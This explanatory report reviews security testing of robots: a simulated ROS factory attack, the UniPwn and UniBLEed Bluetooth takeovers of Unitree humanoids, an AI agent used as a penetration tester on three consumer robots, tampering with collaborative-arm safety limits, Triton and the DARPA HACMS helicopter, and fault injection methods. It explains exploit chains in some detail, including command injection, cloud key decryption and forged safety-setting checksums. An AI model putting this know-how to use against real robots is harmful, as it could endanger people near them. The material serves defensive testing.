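The longest attack began on a developer's computer in the office. The team assumed that the attacker already controlled this computer and that it could log in to the central control station without a password, which the researchers say is a common but insecure arrangement in industry. They then exploited a flaw in a core ROS package, which turned incoming text into program objects without checking it, so an attacker could write text that made the computer run their code. This gave the team control of the central station, which coordinated the other ROS computers and was allowed through the barriers between network levels. From there they could send commands to the robots.

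The second attack started from a control station inside the factory network. The team impersonated other computers and flooded the connections between ROS programs until the programs could no longer communicate properly. In the third attack, they redirected the traffic between two control stations through their own computer. They could then record genuine commands and resend them later, or change them on the way, while an operator would not know the robots' true state.

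The fourth attack went in the opposite direction, from a robot to the network. The team played an insider with access to the robots' controllers and tried to break into one protected by the Robot Immune System, but failed. They then took over an unprotected controller through flaws the manufacturer knew about but had not fixed, and used it to enter the ROS network.

All four attacks met the main goal, and the team reached five of the six robots. Two of the five had the Robot Immune System on their controllers. It failed to stop the attacks because the harmful commands came from the robots' usual control stations, which it had learned to treat as trusted. The sixth robot also had the product, and the team failed to reach it.

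The published results are partly inconsistent. The summary table lists the sixth robot as reached in the fourth attack, although the text says twice that the attempt failed. The table also marks the main goal as met for a variant of the first attack, in which someone with a limited account gains wider privileges, but the researchers write in the text that they ran out of time and money to confirm this.

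They also tested their own company's product. They deserve credit for reporting that it failed to protect two robots, but its success with the sixth is modest evidence in its favour. The fourth attack relied on known flaws, and the product includes patches for known flaws. The robot's manufacturer might have achieved the same result by fixing the software itself.

The team simulated every machine and network element in the exercise, according to *alurity, a toolbox for robot cybersecurity* (2020), which describes the simulation software. The simulated controllers exposed the same services and software versions as real ones, so they were a reasonable place to look for a way in. But taking control of a robot meant taking control of its simulated controller, so the exercise can't show how a real arm would have responded or whether its safety functions would have stopped it.

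A simulated line also has no shift supervisor to notice something odd, so the exercise tested the technical defences but not how an organisation responds. Alias Robotics reports a separate penetration test on a compact version of the ABB controller, with the same model of arm that Quarta and colleagues used, which found about 25 flaws. The ROS exercise used far fewer flaws but showed how an attacker could combine them to get from an office computer to a robot's controls.

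### Two ways into a humanoid

Tests of real humanoids have mostly targeted Unitree's robots. Makris and Finisterre published an attack called UniPwn in September 2025, and Olivier Laflamme published another, UniBLEed, in August 2026. Both can give an attacker within Bluetooth range root access to a G1, by different routes.

UniPwn exploited the way a new owner connects the robot to Wi-Fi. The owner's phone sends the encrypted network name and password to the robot over Bluetooth. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that every robot used the same encryption keys, which Makris had already published. The robot verified users only by checking for a fixed word encrypted with those keys, so anyone with the keys could pass.

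The second part was a command injection, a flaw in which a program treats data as an instruction. An attacker could enter a command in place of the network name or password, and the robot would run it with root access when it tried to connect. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids shared the vulnerable firmware. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre add the R1 humanoid.

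UniBLEed took more work. Laflamme spent about three months on the G1, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026). Laflamme disclosed two separate chains of flaws, one starting over Bluetooth and the other from the robot's local network.

In the Bluetooth chain, the attacker first connects to the robot without pairing and asks for its secret key. The robot sends the key in an encrypted form that only Unitree's servers can decrypt. Unitree's cloud service decrypted the key for anyone logged in to a free account, whether or not they owned the robot. The design would have been sound if the servers had checked who was asking.

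With the key, the attacker can use the robot's Wi-Fi setup. A malformed password adds extra text to a configuration file, which makes the robot join the attacker's hotspot. The final flaw is a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data to a section of memory than the section can hold and overwrites the adjacent memory. Laflamme used this to replace a reference to the code that the program would run next, so the robot ran his command with root access. The robot places its programs at random locations in memory to prevent such attacks, but he used another flaw to find the program's location.

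The network chain starts with an attacker on the same local network as the robot. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists three weaknesses. A gateway passes messages into the robot's middleware without checking the sender, and a secret key sits in a file that any program on the robot can read. The chatbot also has a path traversal flaw, which lets an attacker name a file so that the computer saves it outside the intended folder. An attacker could use this to put a program in a folder whose contents the robot runs with root access.

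| | UniPwn | UniBLEed over Bluetooth | UniBLEed over the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots affected | Go2, B2, G1, H1 and R1 | G1 EDU | G1 EDU |
| Access needed | Bluetooth range | Bluetooth range and, for the cloud step, a free Unitree account | The robot's local network |
| Main flaws | Shared keys, command injection | No pairing, no ownership check, unsafe handling of a password, buffer overflow | No sender check, readable key, path traversal |
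| Use of Unitree's cloud | None | Decrypts the robot's key | None |
| Control gained | Root access | Root access to the movement computer | Root access |

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the official description of the Bluetooth chain, states that attackers need neither pairing nor credentials. That is true of the connection to the robot, but it leaves out the account they needed for the cloud step. Anyone could open such an account, but requiring one gave Unitree a place to intervene. In July 2026 the company added the missing ownership check. This closed the route to strangers' robots, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), though at the time of disclosure owners could still obtain the keys to their own.

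#### From one robot to the next

Both attacks are "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could attack others nearby without human help. IEEE Spectrum quotes the UniPwn researchers' claim that robots could form a self-spreading network, but doesn't describe a trial. Laflamme tested the idea with two robots in one room.

That test is good evidence that one G1 can infect another, but much weaker evidence that the attack would spread through a warehouse of fifty, where some robots might be switched off, run different firmware or be out of range. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) describes the attack as spreading from robot to robot "indefinitely", which a test with two machines doesn't show. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports another demonstration of robots infecting each other, at a hacking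 competition in Shanghai.

To spread to another robot, an infected G1 also needs the cloud service to decrypt that robot's key. Since July, the service should refuse to do this for an account that doesn't own the robot, which would presumably stop an outbreak from spreading between owners. A laboratory that registers all its robots to one account might get less protection, because an attacker who got into the account could request every key.

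### Root access and a swinging fist

The UniBLEed attack reached the G1's locomotion computer, which controls how the robot walks. An intruder there is more worrying than one in, say, a separate computer for speech. Laflamme listed what an intruder might do from there, including tampering with the movement software and disabling collision detection on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). These predictions are plausible, but Paganini's account doesn't include a demonstration of them. The published proof for UniPwn was a reboot, which interrupts the robot but doesn't show that an attacker can steer it.

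An intruder with root access still has to work out how to command the joints, keep the robot balanced and get past any checks in the motor electronics. Darknavy's researchers spent two weeks on part of this problem. The cheaper version of the G1 has software limits that block certain complex movements, and Unitree had disguised the relevant code to make it hard to analyse. After decoding it, the team removed the limits and programmed new movements. At the December 2025 conference, they showed the robot throwing hard punches at a test dummy when it heard a code word.

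The dummy demonstration showed what modified software could make the robot do. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes another demonstration that combined a takeover with a threatening movement. Darknavy's Qu Shipei took control of a Unitree humanoid in front of a reporter. After about a minute, the light on its head turned from blue to red and it stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed towards the reporter, swinging its fist.

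The reporter saw the robot move, which is better evidence of physical danger than a root login. But neither report of Darknavy's work gives the speed or force of the blows or identifies the built-in protections that were active, so a plant or laboratory couldn't use these demonstrations to estimate how badly a G1 might injure someone.

An attacker may not need root access. Darknavy's team could steer the G1 through its ordinary commands by imitating its remote control, and a robot can walk into somebody or off a loading dock without any changes to its software. Qu, Xu and Xiao, in *Skynet Starter Kit*, also report a flaw in Unitree's cloud management that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. Testers should therefore record the access they gained separately from the movement they produced.

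### An AI agent as the tester

AI agents can now do some of this work. Alias Robotics develops CAI (Cybersecurity AI), an open-source program in which language models run security tools, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

In the 2025 study of the G1, the researchers ran the CAI agent on the robot's own computer and directed it at Unitree's cloud servers. The agent mapped the connections and listed possible attacks. The servers rejected its anonymous login attempts, and the researchers did not carry out the logins it had prepared using the robot's certificates. The paper lists "autonomous exploitation capability" among its findings, but the agent prepared for an attack without breaking into the servers.

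In a March 2026 study, the team used CAI on three consumer robots: a Hookii lawnmower, a Hypershell exoskeleton and a HOBOT window cleaner. They gave the agent only the name of each product. It then looked for network and radio interfaces, tested them for weaknesses and developed working attacks where it could. Human operators guided the agent throughout and stepped in when the tests extended to the makers' cloud servers.

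#### What the agent found

The study reports 38 vulnerabilities, which the researchers rated themselves.

| Robot | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawnmower | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Exoskeleton | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Window cleaner | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| All three | 16 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 38 |

On the lawnmower, the agent found a debugging service that gave anyone on the local network root access without a login. The mower's files contained a password for the manufacturer's message server, and every mower of that type used the same one. The server's management page still had its default password. The agent could use that page to see 267 connected mowers and their internet addresses.

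Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that they confirmed they could send commands to any of these mowers, but they don't describe making one move. The figure of 267 is the number of mowers visible through the server. The shared password is still dangerous, because someone who takes apart one mower can learn how to reach the rest.

The window cleaner provides the clearest evidence of physical control. It accepted Bluetooth connections without authentication, and the researchers confirmed 16 commands, including motor control, movement in different directions and spraying water. The robot also accepted recorded commands when the researchers resent them. They suggest that an attacker might be able to turn off the suction while the robot is clinging to a window, but they report no test of this. The stated range of up to about 70 metres comes from the radio module's data sheet.

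The exoskeleton could be the most dangerous of the three, because its motors act directly on a person's legs. It too accepted Bluetooth connections without authentication. While reading the app's code, the researchers noticed that a number conversion might turn negative motor values into large positive ones and so reverse a motor's direction. They did not confirm this with a working attack, so the evidence that an attacker could cause a harmful movement is weak.

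The robots were plainly insecure, but the 38 entries represent fewer than 38 separate, confirmed software flaws. Two entries concern privacy law and have no technical severity score. Two more on the exoskeleton, including the motor reversal, are based only on reading code. The researchers inferred another from a chip's usual factory settings, and they saw one flaw only once and couldn't reproduce it. Two of the lawnmower's entries describe largely the same unencrypted connection.

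#### Is expertise still a barrier?

The researchers conclude that anyone with access to modern AI tools can now do what once required deep knowledge of robots. They estimate that the three assessments took CAI about 7 hours in total and would have taken human experts 33 hours. The 33-hour figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's opening summary, where they write that the same findings would previously have taken months.

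These times are approximate, and the researchers state that they are not controlled measurements. For comparison, an independent human team examined the exoskeleton without relying on the agent to lead the work, and obtained similar results in about 5 hours. The researchers didn't match the two teams for skill, tools or starting knowledge, and they report no equivalent human test for the lawnmower or the window cleaner.

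The larger problem is that the study didn't test beginners. Most of its authors work for Alias Robotics, and the others include experienced security researchers such as Laflamme. Even if the agent received only a product name, experts can help it a great deal by recognizing promising leads and telling it where to continue. An experiment with expert operators can show that AI speeds up experts, but not how far someone with no training would get.

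Alias Robotics also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It develops CAI and sells the Robot Immune System, and the paper argues that defences like the Robot Immune System must evolve to include AI agents. This doesn't make the flaws less real, since anyone with the same mower can easily check for an open debugging service. But the broader claim calls for more caution because it depends on the researchers' own time estimates.

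The three robots were also easy targets. Their main weaknesses were missing logins, default passwords and passwords left in files, all of which security testers look for first. Darknavy's researchers needed only an hour to take control of a robot dog from another Chinese company, Deep Robotics, but two weeks to decode the G1's movement software. Laflamme, a co-author of the consumer-robot study, spent three months on the G1 and finished five months after the study appeared. The accounts of these projects don't report how much AI help the researchers had, so we can't tell from them how much difference it made. The time needed does seem to depend heavily on the robot's defences and on how far into the system the tester wants to go.

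The claim may well be right for simple flaws of this kind. An agent that can find an open service, read an app's code and try commands removes much of the work that used to deter casual attackers. To test the claim properly, researchers could give the same robots and time limit to beginners and experts, with some people in each group using an agent. They would count only confirmed flaws and score separately whether each person moved a motor.

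## Which protections still hold once an attacker is inside?

In some tests, the owner gives the red team a foothold, such as full control of one computer inside the robot, and asks how far they can get from there. Office-security teams call this an assumed breach. The longest attack in the 2020 ROS exercise started this way, on a developer's computer that the testers already controlled.

A plant usually learns more about physical risk from such a test than from another search for a way in. The chance that an attacker causes harm has two parts:

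P(harm) = P(entry) × P(harm | entry)

The first factor is the chance that an attacker gets in, and the second is the chance that an attacker who has got in causes harm. Testers learn about the first by searching for entry points, but it can change suddenly when somebody finds a new flaw. ABB repaired its controller in 2016, for example, and had to issue another advisory for it in 2024. The second factor tends to change more slowly because it depends mostly on the robot's design. Since P(entry) can't exceed 1, P(harm) can't exceed P(harm | entry), even if every login on the site fails. Testers can rarely put a number on either factor, but they can often find out whether a particular protection stops them.

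Which protections still hold depends on where the attacker starts. Someone who controls the milling arm's pendant may be able to do much less than someone who controls its main computer, so a report has to state what access the testers started with.

### Wires, a second computer or a setting

Suppose the testers have root access to the main controller of the milling arm. Three kinds of protection might still prevent a dangerous movement.

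Pressing a hardwired emergency stop opens an electrical circuit, which makes relays cut the power to the motors and the brakes close. No software is involved, so an intruder who has taken over the main controller can't override it. A separate safety controller is a second computer that monitors the arm's speed and position and can cut the power itself. It can enforce a speed limit while the arm is working, without anyone having to press a button. A software-only limit is a setting or a check in the main controller. It prevents many accidents, but an intruder with root access can usually change it.

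| Protection | What it depends on | How a tester checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardwired emergency stop | Sound wiring, relays and brakes, and a person who reaches the button in time | Trace the circuit, then press the button while the compromised controller keeps commanding movement, and measure whether the motors lose power |
| Separate safety controller | Its own program, settings and sensors, and every computer that can change them | Try to reach it from the main controller and make a harmless change, and find out whether both computers rely on the same sensor |
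| Software-only limit | The computer that the attacker already controls | Change the limit to a safer value and see whether the arm follows it |

The last check is safe to run because it lowers the manual speed limit, from 250 to 200 millimetres per second. If the arm slows down and no alarm goes off, an intruder could probably raise the limit the same way. Some controllers might accept a lower limit but refuse a higher one, so the testers should also try a higher value with the motors disconnected.

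It isn't always obvious which kind of protection a robot has. On some machines, the emergency button is wired to a computer, and a program decides what to do with the signal. From the outside, this button looks the same as one that works without software. Similarly, the danger from the software mode display on the ABB arm depended on whether the protective stop worked without the computers behind the display.

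Cutting the power isn't always safe either. A factory arm with good brakes will hold its position, but a walking humanoid may fall on someone, and a helicopter can't simply switch off in the air. Humanoids and helicopters need a protection that keeps them under control, which is harder to separate from software than a power cutoff is.

### A collaborative arm with editable limits

Collaborative robots work next to people without a fence, so their safety depends heavily on limits to their speed, force and working area. *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots*, by the security company IOActive, describes an attack on these limits in three Universal Robots arm models. The attack combined six flaws, including missing login checks and a memory error that gave root access. An attacker on the robot's network could change the stored safety limits, remove the virtual walls around the working area,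 disable the inputs for emergency buttons and sensors, and then move the arm at will.

Installers often write down the checksum of the safety settings, as OSHA suggests, but IOActive produced altered settings with the same checksum. A simple checksum catches accidental changes but protects much less against an attacker who can choose new settings to match it. A digital signature would be stronger if the signing key were kept off the robot.

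IOActive ran the demonstration on Universal Robots' own simulator, using the control software from the real robot. This is good evidence that an intruder could change the settings, but a wired emergency stop might still have cut the power to a real arm. IOActive cites a Montreal laboratory's finding that one of the three models can fracture a skull even at low speed. The finding supports the claim that a failure of the limits would be dangerous, but it doesn't show that every protection would fail.

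IOActive reported the flaws to Universal Robots in January 2017. They were still unpatched that August, according to Dark Reading's *How to Hack a Robot*, and the company said it was aware of the report. Its manual now has a section, *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment*, on strengthening the robot against such threats.

### When the safety controller is the target

A separate safety controller would have been harder to attack than a settings file, but attackers have reached such controllers too. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East installed malware called Triton on controllers designed to shut the plant down safely in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how they moved from the office network to the network that operated the plant, and from there to the safety system.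 The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute.

Disabling a safety controller removes the protection that should act when something else goes wrong, though it doesn't cause an accident by itself. An intruder who has already crossed the plant's operating network may be able to cause the initial fault too. One group of attackers had a path to both the operating network and the safety controller, so the plant could no longer rely on them to fail independently.

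Nobody was hurt, partly because the attackers made mistakes. Bugs in the Triton malware caused an anomaly, several of the safety controllers detected it, and the plant shut itself down. The controllers' self-checks helped, but they might have missed a version of the malware that worked properly.

The controllers also had a physical protection, a key switch on the cabinet. According to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government advisory, Triton could deliver its payload only if it had access to the safety network and the key was in the "PROGRAM" position. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* reports that the key was in that position during the attack, and that the plant had connected the safety system to its operations network against standard advice. At a conference covered in Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric*, the manufacturer said the attackers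 had also used a previously unknown flaw in the controller's firmware.

A safety controller can therefore be connected to other networks even if the drawing shows it as separate. For a robot with a similar controller, the testers should look for any network path to it, including a laptop that engineers plug into both the controller's network and another one. They should also check at the cabinet whether the key is in the programming position, which takes a minute and requires no hacking. The FBI recommends an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the key is in that position, and testers can check the alarm by turning the key.

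### What ISO 10218 asks

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds cybersecurity requirements for both the robot itself (Part 1) and the complete installation (Part 2), including the gripper, the fence and the task program.

Part 2 of the standard (ISO, 2025) has two clauses on cybersecurity, one in the design requirements and one on what the instruction handbook must cover. The design clause is less than a page long, in a standard of more than 220 pages. Other clauses cover the settings of safety functions and how to verify them, and these are directly relevant to the kind of change IOActive made.

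According to ANSI, the standard allows an operating mode to have either a selector that locks in each position, such as a key switch, or another means of restricting access, such as a code. An intruder on the network can't turn a key, but may be able to get past a code by compromising the computer that checks it. A tester therefore can't infer from compliance that a protection will still work once the controller is compromised.

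Part 1 also doesn't apply to military or airborne robots, medical robots, consumer products or service robots in places open to the public, according to ISO (2025). It would cover the milling arm, but not a robotic lawnmower or the helicopter in the most thorough published test of this kind.

### A helicopter compromised within an hour

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. It was one of the test vehicles in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that the US military research agency DARPA started in 2012. The researchers wanted to know whether formal methods could protect vehicles from attack. These methods use computer-checkable mathematical proofs to show that software meets its specification.

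The helicopter has two main computers. The mission computer communicates with the ground station, manages the route and controls the camera. The flight computer reads the flight sensors and moves the controls. This division resembles the one between the ABB arm's planning and motor computers, and at first it gave the helicopter about as little protection.

DARPA hired professional penetration testers as the red team and gave them the documentation and source code. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to cyberattacks, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* reports that the red team compromised it within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory problems in other companies' components. The testers then moved from the first computer they compromised to the flight computer. They could have crashed the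 helicopter or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the team behind the operating-system core that later protected it.

### Building walls inside the computer

That core is the seL4 microkernel, the small part of an operating system that must have full control of the processor. It has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof of correctness is about 480,000 lines long. It puts each program in a separate partition with its own memory. A program can send data to another partition only through channels the designers have specified.

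The researchers and Boeing's engineers rebuilt the software that handled navigation and communication with the flight computer, mostly in a programming language that rules out common memory errors. They also added a component that rejects commands from any ground station that can't authenticate itself. The camera software and the data recorder kept most of their old code, and each ran on its own copy of Linux in its own partition. *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the final report by the project's lead contractor, Rockwell Collins, notes that the red team could also use these partitions as "jumping off points."

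An intruder confined to the camera partition could still send false coordinates through a permitted channel. These could misdirect the helicopter in one flight mode, in which it circles whatever point on the ground the camera is pointed at. In *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (McKenna, 2017), Cofer says "the aircraft is being guided by the camera itself". For such cases, the team added a geofence, a program outside the camera partition that makes the helicopter circle in place if it is about to leave a permitted area.

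### Six weeks, then a foothold

After the second phase of the rebuild, the red team had six weeks to attack the helicopter and a quadcopter with a similar design. The testers again had full knowledge of the design and all the source code, but they failed to break in remotely (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*).

The organisers also gave them root access to the Linux partition that ran the camera software, so they could run any code there. They could disrupt the camera, as expected, but they could not get out of the partition or affect the flight of either vehicle.

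This second result is more informative. The remote test might have failed because the radio link was well protected, in which case it didn't test the defenses behind the link. With root access to the camera partition, the testers could attack the barriers between partitions directly. They also knew exactly how the designers had built those barriers, so their failure is strong evidence that the barriers work.

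In a demonstration in April 2017, the team attacked an insecure and a secure version of the quadcopter, starting from the camera's Linux partition in both cases. On the insecure version, they read memory outside the partition, replaced the encryption keys and locked out the real operator. They then flew the quadcopter away and landed it in "hostile territory".

When the attackers made the same attempt on the secure version, they saw only blank memory. They then tried to overwhelm the computer with a program that kept copying itself. The program crashed the camera's copy of Linux, but the quadcopter kept flying under its operator's control, and the operator restarted the camera software within seconds. The attackers had the same foothold in both flights, so the different outcomes are good evidence that the new software was responsible. Because the insecure version had a known flaw in its partition,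 the comparison doesn't show how often such flaws occur.

### What happened in the air

DARPA writes that the red team repeated its attack while the Little Bird was flying with two test pilots on board, and again failed to get out of its partition. DARPA says it trusted the software enough to risk the pilots' lives.

Rockwell Collins describes a more limited test. The team planned two flights for the final demonstration, held in Arizona in February 2017. On the first, the helicopter would carry its old software and a virus that the red team had written in advance. The virus entered through the data recorder's USB port, spread to the camera controls and folded the camera away. On the second flight, with the new software, the same virus stayed in the data recorder's partition.

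Boeing's engineers prepared the other attack by altering the camera software to report a false position on a mountain outside the permitted area. The geofence was meant to stop the helicopter before it crossed the boundary. Cofer and colleagues confirm that the upgraded software defeated both attacks.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* also links the flight with the test in which the red team had root access to the camera partition. The accounts agree that the isolation held, but they differ on how freely the red team could attack in the air. Fisher and colleagues say the "full-scale cyber-attack" during flight was on the quadcopter, not the helicopter. The six-week assessment is therefore better evidence that skilled attackers couldn't find a way out of the partition. The helicopter flight shows that the protections worked against two prepared attacks on a full-sized aircraft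 without slowing its software enough to affect the flight.

### What the result supports

In its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the red team called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack" and said it had found no memory errors or breaches of isolation in the formally verified components. This result is impressive because the helicopter had previously been compromised within an hour, but it applies only to particular components and particular attackers.

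The proofs don't quite support DARPA's stronger claim that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* lists the full set of proofs as current only for one family of ARM processors, while the helicopter's mission computer had an Intel processor. It also describes the link between the proofs and the security analysis of the whole system as informal. The proofs assume the hardware works correctly and don't cover the drivers, the programs that operate individual devices. Drivers caused the project's worst debugging problems. The six weeks of testing matter partly because they covered the complete system, including the parts without a proof.

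#### Commands from the right person

The designers assumed that an authorised user is allowed to give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft. They thought it would be a mistake to decide in advance what a military operator might need to do. As a result, their software could reject a forged command but had no general way to recognise a harmful one sent from a genuine account. Cofer and colleagues concede that there is no simple remedy if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity.

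To avoid changing the ground station's software, the team put the authentication component between the ground station and its radio. Malware on the ground station could presumably send commands through this component, which would authenticate them like any others. The geofence, a simple rectangle, would limit where the helicopter could go but would not prevent a harmful manoeuvre inside that area.

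Other drones have the same problem. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) notes that the protocols linking drones to their ground stations don't account for misuse by an attacker or an unskilled pilot. To test this, a red team would start with access to the ground station. On the milling arm, it would start with the operator's login.

#### Jamming

No software on the aircraft can prevent an attacker from jamming its radio signal. The designers could only specify what the helicopter should do when it loses contact, so their guarantee that it would promptly carry out genuine commands applied only while the link worked. A tester can cut the link and check whether the aircraft follows its plan for lost contact. Whether that plan is safe depends on the surroundings, since continuing a route may be sensible over a desert but dangerous near an airport.

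#### The computer that flies the helicopter

The flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a formal proof. The innermost control loop, which keeps the helicopter stable, also kept its old code. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the flight computer had no direct contact with the outside world, and an attacker would first have to get through the mission computer and seL4.

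This is a reasonable way to use limited effort, but it means that the old code relies on the barrier between it and an attacker. In the tests that Cofer and colleagues describe, an intruder who started in a non-critical onboard component, such as the camera software, couldn't reach the flight computer. The tests don't cover an intruder who gets in another way, for example through a maintenance connection or a tampered part.

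The helicopter's flight computer uses weaker control gains on the ground than in the air, because strong corrections would make the aircraft unstable while it is standing on its skids. In Boeing's simulator, Rockwell Collins' team assumed that an attacker had fooled the software into registering a flying helicopter as being on the ground. With the weaker gains, the simulated aircraft could lose control. The team did not write an attack that produced the false result, so the simulation does not show how likely such an error is. A formally verified version of the ground-sensing program handled one simulated attack correctly.

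### Why fly it with people aboard?

The pilot's controls were probably a better reason to allow a flight test than the proofs and the six weeks of failed attacks. The Little Bird's safety pilot could switch off the autonomous system and fly by hand, so the crew would have had a way to recover even if the isolation had failed. Rockwell Collins states that the manual override kept the flight safe whatever changes engineers had made to the mission computer.

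The choice of attacks also limited the danger. Folding the camera away can ruin a mission, but the helicopter keeps flying. The false coordinates would have led it towards a boundary on a map, with a pilot ready to take over. The team ran the ground-sensing attack only in the simulator because it judged a demonstration near the ground too risky, even with the safety pilot on board. It didn't fly the verified version of that program either, so it apparently didn't consider a proof sufficient reason for a flight test.

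Reviewers outside the project also had to agree. The Air Force Research Laboratory held a technical review in November 2016 and asked for more information, including the data the team planned to collect. A safety review followed in January 2017, and the team made verification and practice flights before the demonstration. It had also flown the rebuilt mission software in July 2015, without an attack, and had used simulations and the quadcopter before moving to the helicopter.

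Flying the 4,700-pound helicopter without a crew would have removed the risk to the pilots but not to people below, and it would have left no one aboard to take over. The pilots also provided useful evidence, since they noticed no difference in handling between the old and new software.

This justification depends on the override being independent of the software under attack. If an intruder could have kept the autonomous system engaged after the pilot tried to switch it off, the pilot would have been at risk too, with no way to intervene. The override therefore needs the same check as the emergency stop on the milling arm. Before anyone flies, testers with control of the computer should try to make it block the override while the aircraft is on the ground, and check whether the pilot can still take over.

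## How are failures injected, and what do they reveal?

Rockwell Collins' team simulated a false ground signal in a flying helicopter by inserting the error directly, without working out how an attacker would cause it. Engineers mostly use this method, called fault injection, to prepare for accidents. It also works for attacks, because a motor responds the same way to a wrong number whether it comes from an intruder or a broken sensor.

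### Freezing an encoder

Suppose that testers want to know what the milling arm does when a joint's encoder stops updating. They would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a component, here the encoder on the shoulder joint.
2. Choose a fault. The reading stays at its last value while the joint keeps moving.
3. Choose a start time, such as two seconds into the lift, when the casting is in the air.
4. Choose a duration, such as 300 milliseconds.
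5. Run the job and record the joint angles, the motor commands and any alarms.
6. Compare the recording with one of the same job without the fault, which engineers call a golden run.

The comparison matters because even a robot with no fault makes small errors. If the tool strays 1 millimetre from its path in both runs, the frozen encoder didn't cause the error.

On a robot that uses ROS 2, a small program placed between a sensor and the software that reads it can inject failures. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes one that corrupts, delays or drops messages, along with a script that shuts down a program to imitate a crash. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025), which covers the software of a driverless racing car, lists five faults for each message: a delay, a constant offset, a multiplier, a value that repeats, and random noise. An offset imitates a sensor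 that has drifted, and a multiplier can imitate a mix-up of units.

The simulator in *Failing Gracefully* (2026) injects hardware failures by changing the simulated robot itself, for example by locking a joint, weakening a motor or jamming the gripper. It does this because adding noise to a control signal doesn't reproduce the physics of a hardware failure.

Testers also need to be able to repeat a run. *EAST* (2026), a method for testing robots in digital twins, includes random seeds in the definition of every test. The simulation derives its chance events from these numbers, so without them testers might never reproduce a collision they saw. The toolkit for self-driving vehicles in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) offers up to four levels of severity for each sensor fault. It schedules faults in bursts, with fault-free frames before and after them.

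A fault injector may not produce the failure that researchers request. *Alpha* (2026) requested sensor delays of about 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds for a simulated arm directed by a language model. The simulator had not stored enough history for any of them, so all three settings produced the same position error of 2.5 centimetres. Someone who looked only at the requested settings would have concluded that longer delays did not increase the error.

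### An attack as a chosen fault

*Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) treats accidental faults, attacks and human errors as wrong values in the variables that describe a robot's motion. It defines each fault by the variable, its correct value, the injected value and the duration. If the milling arm's encoder reads 10 degrees too low for half a second, the fault is the same under this definition whether an intruder or a loose encoder caused it.

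| Fault | Possible accident | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Biased reading | An encoder slips on its shaft | An intruder falsifies the calibration |
| Frozen reading | A sensor program hangs | An intruder keeps resending an old message |
| Late message | A processor overheats and slows down | An intruder floods the network |
| Lost message | A connector comes loose | An intruder blocks or jams the link |
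| Corrupted value | A programmer confuses two units | An intruder alters a command on its way to the motor |
| Loose joint | A gearbox wears out | None through software alone, though bad control settings could look similar |

*Physical AI* (2026) links similar failures to their consequences. For example, lost packets leave a controller working with outdated feedback, and an overheated processor delays commands.

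A fault caused by an attacker may still be worse, because the attacker can choose a value that the robot will accept. *Securing Autonomous Service Robots through Fuzzing, Detection, and Mitigation* (2020) first tested a cleaning robot's control program with randomly generated sensor values, which the program rejected as anomalies. The paper then worked out which distances the program would expect at each stage of approaching an obstacle, and sent false distances that matched them. Testing with random values alone would have overstated the robot's security, because no competent attacker would send them.

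### Giving each run a score

Testers who want to run thousands of injections need an automatic way to judge them. A test oracle is the rule that decides whether a run passed or failed. Suppose that a robot's tool must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person, and that d(t) is the distance between them at time t. The score for the run is the smallest value of the distance minus 0.5:

score = min over t of [d(t) − 0.5]

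A positive score means that the tool always kept its distance, and a negative score means that it came too close at least once.

In a simple example, the tool moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The controller orders a stop when the distance sensor reads 1 metre, and the tool needs another 0.2 metres to brake, so without a fault it stops 0.8 metres from the person. If the sensor's messages arrive late, the tool travels an extra metre for every second of delay.

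| Delay | Closest approach | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 m | +0.30 | Pass |
| 0.10 s | 0.70 m | +0.20 | Pass |
| 0.20 s | 0.60 m | +0.10 | Pass |
| 0.38 s | 0.42 m | −0.08 | Fail |

A search program can use these numbers to find worse runs. For example, if a delay of 0.1 seconds scores +0.20 and a delay of 0.2 seconds scores +0.10, the program tries even longer delays until the score drops below zero. If the oracle returned only "pass" or "fail", both runs would pass, and the program would have no basis for choosing between them.

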